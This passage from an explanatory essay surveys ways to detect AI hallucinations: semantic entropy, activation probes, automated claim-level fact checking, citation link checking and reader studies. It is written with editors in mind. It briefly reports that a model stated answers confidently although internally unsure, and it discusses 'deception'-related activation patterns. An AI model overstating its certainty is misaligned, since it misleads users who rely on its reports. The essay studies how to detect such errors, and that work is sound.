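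If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean false answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

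1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten, with the software set to vary its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the share *p* of answers in each group, and from these the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

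Suppose ten answers, grouped by meaning, fall into groups of five, three and two. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30, the maximum. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The answers are grouped by meaning because a model may phrase one correct answer in ten ways, which would count as disagreement if a program compared only the words.

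Researchers usually report such a test's performance as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for deception cues, a test with an AUC of 0.79 can classify about 72 percent of answers correctly when half of them are wrong.

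The test misses any error that the model repeats consistently. If a misconception is common in the training text, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy is then 0. Naser's results give an idea of how often repetition misleads. He put each request to each model three times, and 88.9 percent of the references that came up at least twice were real, compared with the 58 percent he could confirm overall. About one repeated reference in nine remained unconfirmed.

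The test can also raise false alarms. Someone who asks ten times for a paper on sleep and memory may get ten different real papers, which gives the maximum entropy. The question must have one right answer, as "Who wrote this paper?" does. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model break a passage into claims and write a question for each claim to answer, then asked each question repeatedly.

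Comparing the output of different models catches some errors that one model repeats. In Naser's audit, 95.6 percent of the works that at least three models cited were real. An editor could use this approach without access to the model that the author used. But this comparison favours famous papers, and an obscure real source that only one model mentions would look just like an invented one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

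A model represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each stage of processing. A probe is a small program that estimates a property of the text from these numbers, in this case whether a statement is false. Researchers collect the activations for many statements they have labelled true or false, then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted total is high for false statements and low for true ones. They then apply the same weights to new text.

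*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models can estimate fairly accurately how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. In such cases, the model's internal activity may be more informative than its wording.

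Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was writing. To get their labels, they had a model with web search check the details in thousands of long answers. On answers by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. By the bell-curve calculation, these scores correspond to at most 82 and 65 percent correct. The probe also takes much less computation, because it needs one answer and semantic entropy needs ten. It marks the suspicious word, whereas most of the deception tests gave a single verdict on a whole account.

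Probes can fail when the new text differs from their training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods and found that they failed after very simple changes, such as adding "not" to the statements. Obeso's probes did carry over to some other tasks, including wrong answers in mathematics. A probe also can't be expected to flag a false statement that the model has learned as firmly as a true one.

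Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* reports that patterns of activity related to deception appear while a model hallucinates, and calls the output a guess rather than a hallucination. That description fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues. However, a pattern that researchers have named "deception" may respond to many kinds of false or fictional text, so its activity is weak evidence that a model means to mislead anyone.

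Outsiders can run a probe only on a model whose internal numbers they can access. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could run probes on their own models and warn users, but their customers cannot run probes on those models. An editor who has only the finished article cannot run one either, because she usually doesn't know which model the author used or what the author asked it.

One possible workaround is to run the published text through an open model and read its internal activity. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model could be used to train good probes for others, so the signal is not entirely specific to the model that wrote the text. But the open model's activity would mostly reflect whether a detail was unfamiliar to that model. The name of a real waitress in Fergus Falls would be as unfamiliar as an invented one, and local reporting is full of such details.

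### Checking a text claim by claim

Splitting a text into claims and comparing each with outside sources requires only the text. Magazine fact-checkers have long worked this way, and programs can now do a version of it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. A language model carries out these steps:

1. It splits the text into single facts. *Wired*'s description of "Jessica Hu, 34, an ordained officiant based in Chicago" would yield her age, her ordination and her city.
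2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question the text was meant to answer.
4. It runs several Google searches for each remaining fact and judges whether the results support it.

The program agreed with paid human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the program right in 76. If those 100 cases were typical, the program was wrong on about 7 percent of all the facts (24 percent of the 28 percent in dispute), plus any on which it and the annotators made the same mistake. The program cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

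If an article contains 100 claims, two of them invented, a program with this error rate would probably catch both but would also wrongly flag about seven true ones. An editor could check the nine flagged claims in an afternoon. The flags are far more useful to her than a verdict on the whole article because they show which claims to look up.

The method works best for public facts and worst for original reporting. A search can refute Relotius's figure for the Trump vote in Fergus Falls, but it can't confirm what somebody said in an unpublished interview. An honest reporter's exclusive quotation and an invented one would therefore both be marked unsupported. Treating every unsupported claim as false would penalise the articles with the most new information.

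A false story can also gain apparent support when other outlets repeat it. Mashable and Fast Company both followed up on the *Wired* article on Minecraft weddings, so a program checking the article that summer could have found two respectable outlets that seemed to confirm it. To notice that both relied on *Wired*, as a human checker might, the program would have to trace each claim back to its origin, which is harder than counting the pages that repeat it.

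Splitting text into claims can also hide an error. In the article that McClatchy's AI tool rewrote, one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. Unless the program kept each experience attached to the right name, each might pass a separate check because somebody did report it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, address the related problem of sentences that can be read in more than one way. Their program extracts a claim only when the context makes the meaning clear. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves some sentences unchecked.

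A model can check the web addresses in its own draft. Rao and colleagues gave models a program that tests addresses and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of addresses that did not work fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of the addresses in its final answers still did not work. For the three larger models, the program could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits.

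This checks only whether a source exists. As with the dead links that Rosenbaum's editors caught, fixing the address does not correct the claim. Wu and colleagues automated the check of whether sources supported the claims in their medical answers, and doctors' independent assessments backed up their results. Programs like theirs need the full source, which for many books and journal articles means paying for access.

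### Whether text cues carry over to models

Some evidence suggests that confabulated passages read differently from true ones, which might help an editor without time for outside checks. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) examined collections of chatbot answers that other researchers had labelled, and found that hallucinated answers were more story-like and more coherent than accurate ones. Glass's and Blair's fabrications also read more like stories than their genuine articles did.

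The similarity may not help an editor much. Sui and colleagues report average differences between groups of short conversational answers. Some collections of such answers include false ones that a model was instructed to write, and these may be livelier than accidental errors. In a magazine, the story-like passages are often the ones the reporter witnessed. The invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh and McIntyre were abstract statements that told no story.

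How certain the text sounds is no better as a cue. The studies of Glass and Blair gave conflicting results on whether fabricators sound more or less certain, and a model's tone depends partly on what raters rewarded during training. The Opus 5 cases show that a model's sentence can sound confident even when the model is uncertain. A hedge such as "I believe this is from her 2017 book" might be a useful warning to the person using the chatbot, but an author who copies the quotation into a manuscript will normally leave the hedge out, so the editor won't see it.

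The verifiability approach, which expects liars to avoid checkable details, fits models worst of all, because they have no fear of discovery. The request seems to determine how specific a model's output is, at least for references. When Naser asked his ten models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. When he requested references, the models supplied authors, titles, journals and years, whether or not the work existed.

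It is better to treat precise details in a model's output as things to check. Obeso and colleagues aimed their probes at names, dates and citations partly because these are the parts of an answer that someone can label as real or invented.

References may be an exception to the general weakness of text cues. Naser trained a program to separate invented references from real ones using only their text. Its AUC was 0.83 on models left out of its training. By the bell-curve calculation, it could classify about 75 percent of references correctly when half are invented, which is better than any single word count in the deception research.

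Naser's test would still be a poor way to search published papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 39 in every 10,000 references on arXiv are invented. A test that caught 75 percent of these and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the rest would flag about 29 invented references and 2,490 real ones, so only about 1 percent of its flags would be right. Naser also trained the test on references straight from the models, whereas authors may have removed the odd-looking ones before publishing. He proposes it as a first screen while a model is writing, when invented references are far more common.

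### How well readers spot a model's errors

In most experiments on this question, people judge a model's answers without looking anything up. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. Participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations also made them more confident, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

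Verschuere and colleagues' rule of judging an account by its detail could therefore backfire with chatbots. A reader who applies the rule will trust a chatbot more the longer it writes, but a chatbot can write at any length about a subject it gets wrong.

Better models may make the reader's task harder. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several generations of models on tasks including arithmetic, anagrams and geography. Early models often avoided difficult questions or gave obviously useless replies. Later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and the people checking them frequently overlooked these errors. Those models are now old, and recent ones make fewer mistakes. But readers who find fewer mistakes also have less reason to keep checking, and truth-default theory would predict that they check less.

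When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the model's explanations so that their tone matched its internal confidence, participants became better at estimating how often the model was right and at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot company could build this into its product. It would help authors such as Rosenbaum and Edwards when they copied a quotation, but not their editors, who would see the quotation only after the author had put it in quotation marks.
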